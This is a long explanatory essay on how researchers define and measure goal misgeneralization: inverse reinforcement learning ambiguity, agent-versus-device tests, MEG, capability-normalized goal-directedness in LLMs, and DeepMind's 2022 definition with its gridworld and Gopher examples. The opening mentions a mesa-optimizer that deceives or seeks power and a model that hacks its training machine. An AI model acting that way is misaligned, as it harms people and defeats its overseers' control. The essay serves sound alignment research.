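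"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) raises some concerns that fit badly into the newer scheme. A commenter asked about a model that hacks the computer it is training on and starts doing damage over the internet before training has finished. The model has not moved to a new setting, so it is unclear which half of the problem this belongs to. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure out of distribution, but a mesa-optimizer might deceive people or seek power in the same situations it trained on.

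### What "perfect" inference would recover

Both approaches in the companion post distinguish a system that loses its capabilities from one that keeps them but pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, had pictured this distinction as two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment. More robustness is always better on a single axis but may not be on two, because people may prefer a system that gets totally confused in a new situation to one that competently pursues the wrong objective. Mikulik found the picture compelling but admitted that there was no obvious way to measure robustness on two axes, whereas a single axis is easy to measure by comparing the system's score in training with its score elsewhere.

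Koch and Langosco showed how serious this difficulty is by questioning the definition they used themselves. It defined the behavioral objective as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover, and they asked what "perfect" could mean.

Suppose an observer infers a system's objective from unlimited data, covering everything the system would do in any situation, and assumes that all of this behavior is optimal. If the mower with the upside-down camera circles, bumps into a chair and stops, the observer must conclude that its objective was to do exactly that. The inferred objective is only a different encoding of the policy. Every system is optimal by an objective inferred this way, so no system can have a capability failure. The objective is also useless, because an observer with that much data already knows whether the mower is safe in every garden.

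Too many objectives fit limited data. Docks and low ground both fit the data from the training gardens, but they lead to different predictions about the terrace, the garden the company is worried about.

A better method might allow for mistakes. It could then describe the mower with the upside-down camera as trying to reach low ground and failing, which is surely the right description. But the method would need a way to identify which movements are mistakes. Suppose a mower always goes the long way around a gravel path. It may be bad at driving on gravel, or it may have learned to avoid gravel for its own sake. Koch and Langosco thought it very unclear how to tell a bias from a strange preference.

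Measuring capability by the intended objective doesn't help, because every capability failure then becomes an objective failure as well. An incapable mower will not do what the intended objective calls for, so the objective inferred from its behavior will differ from the intended one.

Koch and Langosco concluded that robustness failures lie on a spectrum, from cases where the capabilities fail to generalize to cases where the objective does, and that nobody can divide it cleanly without understanding how a model's internal objectives work. They kept both terms because the two ends look so different. Even their main example can be described either way. Someone could say that the agent in the coin game lacks the ability to pursue coins, but Koch and Langosco thought it more natural to say that it can avoid obstacles and get through levels, and that it heads for the end of the level. Their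 definition gave them no way to prove this, though a stronger word than "natural" might be justified given how much the agent can do.

Koch seems to have thought that there is more to goals than behavior. In a discussion the following month, Koch agreed that researchers need a notion of intent that is not purely behavioral, and objected only to restricting that notion to mesa-optimizers. Koch thought it should also cover messier cases, in which several internal representations, heuristics or proxies compete to determine what the system does.

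### Planner and reward

More testing seems able to solve the problem of limited data. Langosco and colleagues, following Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, describe two ways in which behavior can leave a reward function undetermined. The first is harmless, because doubling every reward changes no decision, even though no observation can reveal whether the rewards were doubled. The second arises when two reward functions, like docks and low ground, recommend the same behavior in every situation observed so far but different behavior elsewhere. An experimenter who can change the environment at will can remove this second ambiguity, provided the agent always acts optimally.

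Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens without that condition. They wanted to know how a machine could learn what people want when people make systematic mistakes. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and incompetence. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and must infer p and R from it.

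Even an observer who knows a policy π completely cannot tell from π alone which reward function it was produced from, because for every reward function there is a planner that produces π from it. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

In a less artificial example, the mower's path forks. The left branch leads to the lowest point of the lawn, and the right branch leads to higher ground. Let R be 1 at the lowest point and 0 everywhere else.

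- A maximizer of R compares 1 with 0 and goes left.
- A minimizer of −R compares −1 with 0 and goes left.

The minimizer is a mower that ranks lower ground as worse and always picks the option it ranks worst. It makes the same choice as the maximizer at every fork in every garden, so no further test of behavior can tell the two apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out this hypothesis, however silly it seems. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Putting a minus sign in front of both planner and reward barely lengthens the program, so the perverse mower is about as simple as the sensible one.

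The simplest pairs of planner and reward function are worse. Any pair that fits a policy must contain enough information to generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some degenerate pairs come very close to that limit. One combines a reward of 0 for everything with a planner that ignores the reward. Another combines a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the policy does, which re-encodes the policy. A description that matches our own judgment of a person has to be longer, because it must also record which of the person's actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann call these results semi-formal because the argument assumes a reasonable programming language for the descriptions, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

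They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that the observer cannot learn from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

This ambiguity matters little for predicting what a given agent will do, because every planner-reward pair that fits the complete policy predicts the same actions, and both mowers go left. It matters when someone changes the planner and keeps the reward. If the company improves the planning of the mower whose reward favors low ground, that mower reaches low ground faster. If the company turns the perverse mower into a good planner, that mower drives uphill. The argument that a wrong objective becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable is about this kind of change, so it needs a way to separate objective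 from capability that behavior alone cannot provide.

### Evidence from outside the behavior

The same difficulty came up in the comments under *2-D Robustness*, where one reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Another commenter, who had worked on robotics, suggested robots that search for a plan that scores well on a reward function written by their engineers. In a new domain the search often fails to find a good plan, so the robot does badly by its own reward function. Everyone involved knows what that reward function was, although somebody could still infer from the robot's clumsy movements that it wanted to be clumsy.

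The first reader asked why anyone should prefer two axes to one if nobody can split a policy into planner and reward. The roboticist answered that Armstrong and Mindermann had ruled out the split only for observers who make no further assumptions, and that in practice we have additional information all the time. People can usually tell incompetence from bad intentions in each other. With AI models, researchers can try different prompts or *fine-tune* the model (train it a little further on new examples).

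This seems right, and the mower example shows how such a test could work. The company trains the mower in a few gardens where the dock is on a terrace. If the mower soon drives to the dock in other terraced gardens, it already had the skills and was using them to get somewhere else. If it needs nearly as much training as a new mower, it probably lacked some ability. The test rests on the assumption that quick learning reveals a skill the mower already had. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is much easier to accept than a complete theory of which movements are mistakes.

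Another commenter proposed a way to quantify Mikulik's capability axis. Researchers would infer a reward function from what the system does out of distribution, train a new system on that reward function until it does equally well, and count the training steps. A high count would mean that the original system was doing something difficult. But the first step is inverse reinforcement learning, which requires an assumption about the planner.

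Such an assumption may not have to be exactly right. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) presents a mathematical framework for determining which errors in a model of the agent's behavior are harmless when inferring its reward, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for each of the standard models. Langosco and colleagues' 2022 definition includes assumptions of this kind, specifying in advance how likely an agent with a given reward function is to behave in any particular way.

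## The 2022 formal definition: is the policy better described as an agent or a device?

Those assumptions come from earlier work on when it makes sense to attribute a goal to a system. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned two of Dennett's stances into competing statistical descriptions of the same system. An observer can describe the system as a *device*, by giving a rule that maps its observations to its actions, or as an *agent*, by naming a reward function and assuming that the system mostly acts to maximize it. The better description is the one that makes the observed behavior more probable.

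They introduced the idea with three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws describe it better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the device description, "if it is colder than the setting, heat", is about as short as the agent description, "keep the room near the setting". The third is the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Describing it as a device takes an enormous list of weights, while describing it as an agent takes one line, "it wants to win at Go", even when the network plays without AlphaGo's tree search.

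So calling a policy an "agent" in this framework is a claim only about its behavior and does not imply internal search. A system that only reacts can be an agent, and so can the lookup table of maze moves, which Hubinger and colleagues would not count as an optimizer.

### How the comparison works

An observer doesn't know in advance which goal an agent has or which rule a device follows, so each side of the comparison is an average over many candidates. Langosco and colleagues write τ for a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run, and define an agent mixture and a device mixture:

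p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

Here η_agt(R) is the weight the observer gives to the reward function R before seeing any behavior, and η_dev(d) is the corresponding weight for the rule d. The other factor in each sum is the probability of the trajectory given that reward function or rule.

Running a device's rule gives that probability, but calculating it for an agent requires an assumption about competence. Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If a mower makes 20 moves, each the only best move for reaching a certain square, the average of (1 − ε)^20 is 1/21. If the observer initially considered 400 target squares equally likely, this goal contributes 1/400 × 1/21, or 1 in 8,400, to the agent mixture. A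 mower that picked among four directions at random would produce the same path about once in a trillion runs.

Mistakes lower the probability without ruling the goal out. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, a triangle in a small grid takes 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that it could have reached in 36. The odds still favor the agent description by about 98,000 to 1. This is a workable way to tell mistakes from strange preferences, but it assumes that mistakes are random. A mower that always detours around gravel makes the same "mistake" every time, which the model cannot represent.

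### Definition 2.1

David Krueger, one of the 2022 paper's authors, proposed using this framework to define goal misgeneralization. Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if, in the out-of-distribution test environment, its reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces.

The observer can then ask which goal the agent has. The posterior weight of each objective is proportional to how well it explains the behavior, multiplied by its prior weight:

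η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

Suppose the mower's two candidate goals are docks and low ground, with equal prior probability, and that a mower with either goal takes the branch that serves its goal at 90% of forks. In the training gardens, the same branch serves both goals, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 no matter how many forks we observe. When different branches serve the two goals, each choice of the branch toward low ground multiplies the odds for low ground by 9, so three such choices raise the odds to 729 to 1.

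A policy can satisfy Definition 2.1 while pursuing the intended objective. Suppose the new garden is so large that the mower's battery dies on the way to the dock. The mower earns zero reward and its path follows the shortest route, so it meets both conditions even though it was heading for the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues' informal description excludes this case because it requires the agent to appear to optimize a *different* reward. Anyone applying the formal definition should therefore also check that the posterior favors an objective other than the intended one.

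### The gridworld test

Laurent Orseau himself ran the 2022 paper's test of the definition, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with walls. It used four types of trajectory:

- **In distribution:** the goal is at a fixed square, and the path is the shortest one there from a random start.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the goal moves to a random square, but the path still takes the shortest route to the old one.
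- **Capability failure:** the path moves at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the route from the original start to the goal, it follows that route to the end.
- **Robust:** the goal moves to a random square, and the path takes the shortest route to it.

Probabilities of whole trajectories are tiny, so the paper reports negative log-likelihoods. A lower number means a better explanation, and a difference of 1 corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in likelihood. With even prior odds, the differences convert to posterior odds as follows.

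| Trajectory type | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 4 million to 1 for agent |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for agent |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for device |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 500 million to 1 for agent |

The paper gives the capability failures a 0.0674 probability of being agents, which is closer to odds of 14 to 1 in favor of their being devices. The difference comes from rounding.

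These verdicts are all as intended, but the test was easy. Orseau's code scripted the trajectories as shortest paths and random walks, rather than taking them from a trained network. The agent mixture contains a near-optimal policy for every accessible square, so it was bound to fit shortest paths well. No trajectory came from the middle of the spectrum that Koch and Langosco had described, where it is unclear whether a system lacks a skill or has another goal.

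The capability failures are also less device-like than the table suggests. If a walker chooses among four moves at random, any particular 50-step path has a negative log-likelihood of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device mixture scored 69, so it predicted these paths about as well as random guessing. The framework has no third category for behavior that neither description fits, and "device" covers both simple reflexes and noise. The original 2018 experiments included clearer examples of devices. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device description by almost 300 million to 1.

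Langosco and colleagues did not run the agent-or-device test on their trained CoinRun or maze policies. For those, they watched the behavior, hypothesized an objective and argued that it was plausible. The goal misgeneralization paths they did test were scripted to match what they had seen in the mazes. A trained mouse that runs straight to the wrong corner would probably be classified as an agent too.

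### Changing the verdict without changing the policy

Definition 2.1 compares the two mixtures directly, which amounts to assuming even prior odds between agent and device. This assumption has little effect on the result. Someone who believed that only one trained policy in a thousand behaves like an agent would still reach odds of about 8,000 to 1 in favor of an agent for the goal misgeneralization paths.

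The contents of each mixture matter far more. For example, hedges might divide a sloping lawn of 400 squares into narrow paths, so that from every square only one move leads toward the low corner, and that move is always downhill. A mower reaches the corner from several starting points without a mistake. If all 400 squares are candidate goals, the correct one has a prior weight of 1/400. If devices can observe which of the four directions is downhill, a rule assigns one of four moves to each of four readings. There are 256 such rules, so the correct one has a prior weight of 1/256. Both descriptions predict every move, so the device description is favored by about 1.6 to 1.

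If the mower behaves exactly as before but devices can observe only whether the square ahead is free, no rule can determine which way to turn at a junction, and the agent description's advantage grows with every junction. If devices keep the tilt sensor but the list of goals shrinks to the four corners of the lawn, the same behavior favors the agent description by 64 to 1.

In the 2022 gridworld test, a device observed only the type of cell it was facing (empty, wall, start or goal), while an agent's policy could use the agent's row and column. That is a reasonable way to model a simple reflex, but neural networks that see the whole screen can have much better reflexes.

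Orseau and colleagues found a case in which the prior over agents determines whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. A triangle heads for one balloon, then turns around and goes to another. The negative log-likelihood is 64.5 for devices and 92.1 for agents that keep one goal, which favors the device description by about a trillion to one. If the prior allows agents to change goals occasionally, the value for agents falls to 30.3, which favors the agent description by an even larger factor. Langosco and colleagues left this switching prior out of their gridworld test. They describe their keys-and-chests agent as collecting keys "while sometimes visiting chests", so the choice of prior could change the result for that agent.

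An observer can also infer a goal only if it is on the list of candidates. Orseau and colleagues classify a triangle that follows walls as a device, though they admit that it is tempting to say it wants to avoid walls. Their only candidate goals were four balloons, so they could not have inferred a goal of avoiding walls.

Listing every possible goal would not help. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that for any deterministic policy, some combination of goal and believed environment makes that policy the only optimal one. In the trivial case, the system believes that any deviation from its actual behavior would make success impossible. This is the re-encoding problem, extended to beliefs as well as goals. McGregor and colleagues call their theorem "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and a challenge for Orseau's approach. That approach can meet the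 challenge only by giving such contrived goals very little prior weight.

Simplicity is the obvious basis for those weights, but it creates a problem here. If each description's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, the evidence for "agent" can never grow beyond a fixed amount. This is because a device can consist of a planner with a goal written into it, so any agent has an equivalent device that is longer only by the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues consider a prior that also penalizes computing time, which loosens this limit. But everything may then start to look like an agent, because the prior doesn't penalize the time an agent spends planning. They suggest compensating by, for example, counting the length of each goal twice. They call the result a subjective probability.

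Langosco and colleagues concede that useful priors over objectives are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a group of interacting agents doesn't fit naturally into either category.

A later formalization, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), avoids the priors by naming the proxy in advance. The paper calls a training situation *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy does badly on the true goal. It proves that if such situations are rare enough, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can count as nearly optimal in training. For example, if the mower's return is scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the dock is away from low ground in one of every 200 training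 gardens, a mower that always goes to low ground loses at most 0.005 on average. A training process that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce this mower. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not establish how likely it is. The approach also doesn't help to discover a proxy that nobody has thought of.

### Goal-directedness by degree

Tom Everitt, who had argued in 2019 that behavioral objectives may predict as well as mesa-objectives, later co-authored *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which measures on a scale how strongly behavior points to a goal, whereas Definition 2.1 is a yes-or-no criterion.

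To compute it for a utility function U, the observer first considers every average level of U that some policy could attain. For each level, the observer takes the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing about the system beyond how well it does. MEG is the predictive success of the best of these model policies, minus the success of pure guessing:

MEG_U(π) = max_π′ E_π [ Σ_t ( ln π′(a_t | s_t) − ln(1/k) ) ]

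In this formula, π is the policy under study, π′ ranges over the model policies, a_t and s_t are the action and situation at step t, and k is the number of available actions.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese to its left or right, and goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best model policy also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a 50/50 guess has ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that wanders at random scores 0.

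A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. They mention that a minus sign could distinguish this mouse from one that runs toward the cheese.

MEG also solves some technical problems. Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score. If the utility function is unknown, the observer can search a class of functions for the one that gives the highest score. To exclude functions that just re-encode the policy, MacDermott and colleagues define utility over outcomes, such as where the mouse ends up, rather than over its actions.

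But MEG drops the device and compares a goal with random guessing, not with a simple rule that might predict just as well. On the hedged lawn, the mower with the tilt reflex gets the maximum score for reaching the low corner, even though "roll downhill" would have predicted every move. Orseau and colleagues' comparison between agent and device is closer to Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal should add predictions we did not already have.

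MEG's more pressing limitation for goal misgeneralization is that it describes behavior only in sampled situations. In the training mazes, a mouse can score equally well for the goal of reaching the cheese and the goal of reaching the corner. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals might be those that still predict behavior after a shift, but leave the idea to future work. They also expect that methods that use a network's internals could be more robust to such shifts, if those methods become practical.

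### Absent cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard direct several of their objections at MEG. The first concerns goals the system cannot influence. In a maze with no cheese, moving randomly is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, moving randomly is again optimal. They argue that MEG therefore fails to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it.

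MEG handles these cases better than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. If every policy leads to the same utility, the most random policy that attains it chooses actions uniformly at random, so MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard notice this for the maze without cheese, but reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes all behaviors equally goal-directed. That is true, but MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures *evidence* of goal-directedness, and that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals. A hungry mouse in an empty maze may still want cheese, and testing this requires putting cheese where the mouse can reach it.

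Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. Further tests can separate descriptions that predict different behavior, but the choice of descriptions also affects how much weight each goal gets. If every goal on a list has equal prior weight, splitting "low ground" into "the lowest point", "the lowest visible point" and "the dampest point" triples the weight of that family of goals before the mower has moved.

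MEG gives higher scores to narrow goals, as an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues illustrates. They calculated an optimal policy for a grid in which any square of a long goal region earned the reward. The policy scored 18.9 for that reward and 35.4 for a utility function fitted to its behavior. It always went to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its behavior better than the goal it was optimal for.

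A system may also favor something that isn't its main goal. Arghal and colleagues gave their grid-walking language model a maze with a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs, yet it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. An observer using Orseau's model would infer that the goal square was the objective and treat the detours as random error, even though they evidently weren't random.

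Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that watch each other. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, so the causal diagram contains a loop and the single-agent calculation no longer applies. Methods from game theory can handle small cases, but the computation they require grows exponentially. Langosco and colleagues had conceded a similar point about multi-agent systems. This limitation has little effect on results from single-player games, but it makes it much less likely that these measures can be applied to AI systems that interact with people and with each other.

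These problems lead Rajcic and Søgaard to deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion for different reasons in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that anyone who attributes agency must first decide where the system ends and its surroundings begin, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adapting.

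The calculations on the hedged lawn support Rajcic and Søgaard's criticism, since the verdict changed with the observer's choices. Orseau and colleagues had already called their definition "relative" in the subtitle of their 2018 paper. Still, two observers who make the same choices will get the same number, and they can check whether it predicts what the system does next. The criticism rules out reporting that a policy "is an agent" without giving the list of goals, the device's observations and the priors. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and keep to suitable settings.

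Even with the choices fixed, a system's past behavior may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a world model guides the agent's actions, and derives bounds on how well past behavior can predict the agent's behavior in an unseen environment.

### Measuring capability first and willingness second

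The confusion between having a goal and being able to reach it has a more direct remedy, which is to measure ability separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities toward a given goal. Their score is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full capability − random performance)

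A model with poor skills can score 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement is noisy. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. They then simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally carefully during the building task. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulation predicts 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score is its actual gain over random pairs divided by the predicted gain, which is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

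Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a suboptimal tower without doing so. GPT-4o carried out a building plan nearly perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when it also had to make the plan. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not to the level predicted from its measured skills.

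Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this approach could in theory handle their examples of stones and black holes. A stone's performance at full capability is the same as its random performance, so its score is 0/0, and an undefined score seems appropriate.

To separate skill from motivation, the method must still assume that short subtasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. If a model already uses less than its full ability when it measures a single block, the researchers will underestimate its skill and overestimate its motivation.

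It also measures willingness only toward the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that a model may have background goals from its training, such as finishing quickly, which would lower its score. On the terrace, the lawnmower would score near zero for reaching its dock even if a separate test had shown that it could climb there. Together, the two results would rule out incompetence but would not show that the mower was heading for low ground. Definition 2.1, by contrast, allows an observer to infer an unknown goal but includes no separate test of skill. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the 2025 paper, had already helped write a capability condition into DeepMind's 2022 definition.

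## DeepMind's 2022 definition: goals as tasks a model performs well

Shah and colleagues define a model's goals as the capabilities it shows without tuning. They call a model *capable* of a task in a given setting if someone can tune it to perform the task well there in little time compared with training a new model from scratch. Tuning might be a little extra training on new examples or, for a language model, a better prompt. They call a model's behavior *consistent with a goal* if the model performs the task well without tuning.

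A *train goal* fits the model's behavior in training, and a *test goal* fits its behavior in a new setting. The lawnmower has at least two train goals, reaching the dock and reaching the lowest point, because it does both equally well in the simulated gardens. In a garden where the dock is on a terrace, reaching the lowest point is a test goal but reaching the dock is not.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if three things are true in the test setting:

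- The model is capable of the intended goal.
- Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

The mower in the low corner clearly meets the second and third conditions. It meets the first if a few practice runs in terraced gardens are enough to train it to go up to the dock.

The definition does not require "an internal representation of a goal", so it gives the same result for the mower with two reflexes, the mower that follows a stored bearing and the mower that compares routes if they end up in the same places. It also does not require a reward function, which Langosco and colleagues need to describe a policy as an agent. A task can be anything a model can do well or badly, including sorting photographs and answering questions.

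### Being able to do the right thing

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition covers any policy that earns little reward out of distribution while behaving more like an agent than a device. Shah and colleagues also require the model to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting. They reason that otherwise the failure is one of capability.

This excludes the mower whose battery dies on the way to a distant dock, which met Langosco and colleagues' formal definition. The mower doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' because no tuning of the network will make the battery last longer. The requirement of "some other goal" would not have excluded it, since the mower performs the task of driving toward the dock very well.

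Suppose instead that the mower's wheels would slip on the terrace's steep bank, and that it drives straight to the low corner without going near the bank. Langosco and colleagues would call this goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure because the mower could not have reached the dock anyway. Calling it a capability failure is odd if we want to know what the mower is heading for, since the same network would make the same trip in a garden with a gentle slope. It makes more sense if we want to know what to fix, because retraining the network won't help until the mower has better wheels.

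The added condition also isn't a very good indicator of danger, because the harm a competent system does while pursuing the wrong goal doesn't depend on whether it could have done the right thing instead.

### A flight assistant with two possible sets of weights

In Shah and colleagues' flight-booking example, an assistant scores each available flight by a weighted sum of its features and books the one with the highest score, an operation called *argmax*. Training sets the weights, which could be [−1, −5, −3] or [1, −5, 2], for example.

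To put names to the numbers, suppose that the features are the fare in hundreds of dollars, the number of stops and the hours of travel. The first assistant then dislikes all three. The second dislikes stops just as much, but it likes high fares and long trips. Each choice in the training data puts a constraint on the weights w, because the flight the user chose has to score higher than the one the user turned down:

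w · (x_chosen − x_rejected) > 0

Suppose that in training the user always picks a nonstop flight over a one-stop flight that is $100 cheaper but takes an hour longer. On the test route, every flight is nonstop.

| Flight | Fare, stops, hours | Score with [−1, −5, −3] | Score with [1, −5, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, chosen | 3, 0, 3 | −12 | 9 |
| Training, rejected | 2, 1, 4 | −19 | 5 |
| Test, cheap and fast | 2, 0, 3 | −11 | 8 |
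| Test, expensive and slow | 6, 0, 5 | −21 | 16 |

Both sets of weights satisfy the training constraint, the first by 7 points and the second by 4. The second assistant gains 5 points by avoiding the stop and 1 from the higher fare, and loses 2 because the trip is shorter. More training choices of the same kind would not distinguish the two assistants. On the test route, the first assistant books the three-hour flight for $200, and the second books the five-hour flight for $600.

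The second assistant hasn't lost any skills and still reads the fares, compares the flights and completes the booking. It is easy to tune because a single training example in which the user chooses the cheaper and faster of two nonstop flights would rule out its weights. It meets all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions, with a test goal of something like "book expensive, slow, nonstop flights".

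This assistant arguably meets the 2019 criterion as well. It gives each alternative an explicit score, and the scores determine what it does. Its objective can be read from the weights, so anyone who sees a weight of +1 on the fare can predict the expensive booking before the assistant makes it. This is true even if one objects that going through a list of flights is hardly a search, or that the programmers supplied the argmax and training supplied only the weights, much as TreeQN's designers supplied its tree.

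Most of Shah and colleagues' other examples show only what a network did in a new setting, which is all the definition requires. They do not show whether the network scored any alternatives.

### Shields after the monsters have gone

One of those examples is *Monster Gridworld*, a small game on a grid that the agent can see in full. The agent gets a reward of +1 for collecting an apple and −1 for touching one of the monsters that chase it. It can also pick up shields. If it has a shield when a monster touches it, both the monster and the shield disappear, and the reward is 0. A good player therefore collects shields while monsters remain and switches to apples once they are gone.

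Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps and tested it on episodes of 200. It correctly picked up shields early in an episode, but after all the monsters had gone, it kept collecting many useless shields instead of switching completely to apples. Another agent, trained on episodes of 100 steps, switched almost entirely to apples in the same test, which shows that the game isn't simply too hard for this kind of agent. The comparison doesn't quite test the capability condition, though. That would require giving the 25-step agent a little practice on long episodes and seeing how fast it improves.

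The 25-step agent's behavior late in an episode is also mixed. It collects too many shields for an agent that wants apples, but its partial switch toward apples makes "collect shields" an imperfect description too. Under the definition, a model either performs a task well or it doesn't, and Shah and colleagues leave the observer to decide where the line is. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, note that neither of the 2022 definitions includes a formal standard for good or bad performance. Shah and colleagues do show a random policy's performance for comparison in two of their examples.

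According to *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post that accompanied the paper, the team knew from the start which mechanism it wanted to show and had to adjust the game quite a bit to get clean results. In one version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the team made the monsters faster. In another, the agent moved more or less at random, possibly because apples and shields were so close together that planning a path brought little benefit. The final behavior is still real, but the example shows that goal misgeneralization can happen and gives little evidence of how often it does.

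### Following the wrong leader

The example with the colored spheres arose unplanned from earlier DeepMind work on *cultural transmission*, in which agents learn by following others. An agent that had learned from an expert bot later followed an anti-expert. In training, the expert could drop out partway through an episode. The trained agent did about as well as the expert when paired with one, but far worse than a random policy when paired with the anti-expert.

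This comparison with a random policy is the best evidence in the example that the agent kept its skills. An agent that had lost them would hit right and wrong spheres by chance. To do much worse than chance, it has to keep reaching wrong spheres, which requires navigation. A random policy is a sensible baseline in this game, but not in every game. Marklund and colleagues point out that random actions are nearly harmless in some environments and could be very destructive in others, so "worse than random" doesn't always mean the same thing.

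Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), in *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, describe the agent's goal as "follow the red agent" (the partner is red in their animation). The agent's behavior fits "copy whatever order the partner uses" at least as well. Someone could test between the two goals by having the partner walk past the spheres without visiting them and seeing whether the agent still follows.

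### Asking what 6 is

The third example uses *few-shot learning* instead of reinforcement learning. In few-shot learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay the same. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model built by DeepMind, a prompt with ten worked examples, each a short dialogue about an expression such as x + y − 3. The model has to ask the user for the values of the unknowns and then give the answer.

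All ten examples had two unknowns. The researchers then tested Gopher on expressions with none, one or three. It handled those with one and three, so it had not simply learned to ask exactly two questions. But it always asked the user at least one question before answering, and when an expression had no unknowns, it asked questions like "What's 6?".

According to the companion post, the researchers had thought that if a task requires a system to gather information, the system might learn to value gathering information for its own sake. They tried the idea on the expressions and it worked immediately. But "value" may not be the right word for what they found. All ten examples contain a question before the answer, and a model that had learned this as the format of the dialogue would do the same thing. The definition doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because in both cases Gopher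 performs the task of asking a question and then answering.

A reader of the post thought it awkward to speak of a language model's goals and attributed Gopher's failure to faulty pattern-matching. The same reader saw the examples generally as capability failures, arguing that the agent in Monster Gridworld, for instance, fails because its surroundings change and it cannot learn from the change. On Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this objection holds depends on how much tuning the agent needs. If a small amount of practice on long episodes is enough, the agent already had the relevant skills. The test would be even easier for Gopher, since adding one example without unknowns to the prompt counts as tuning.

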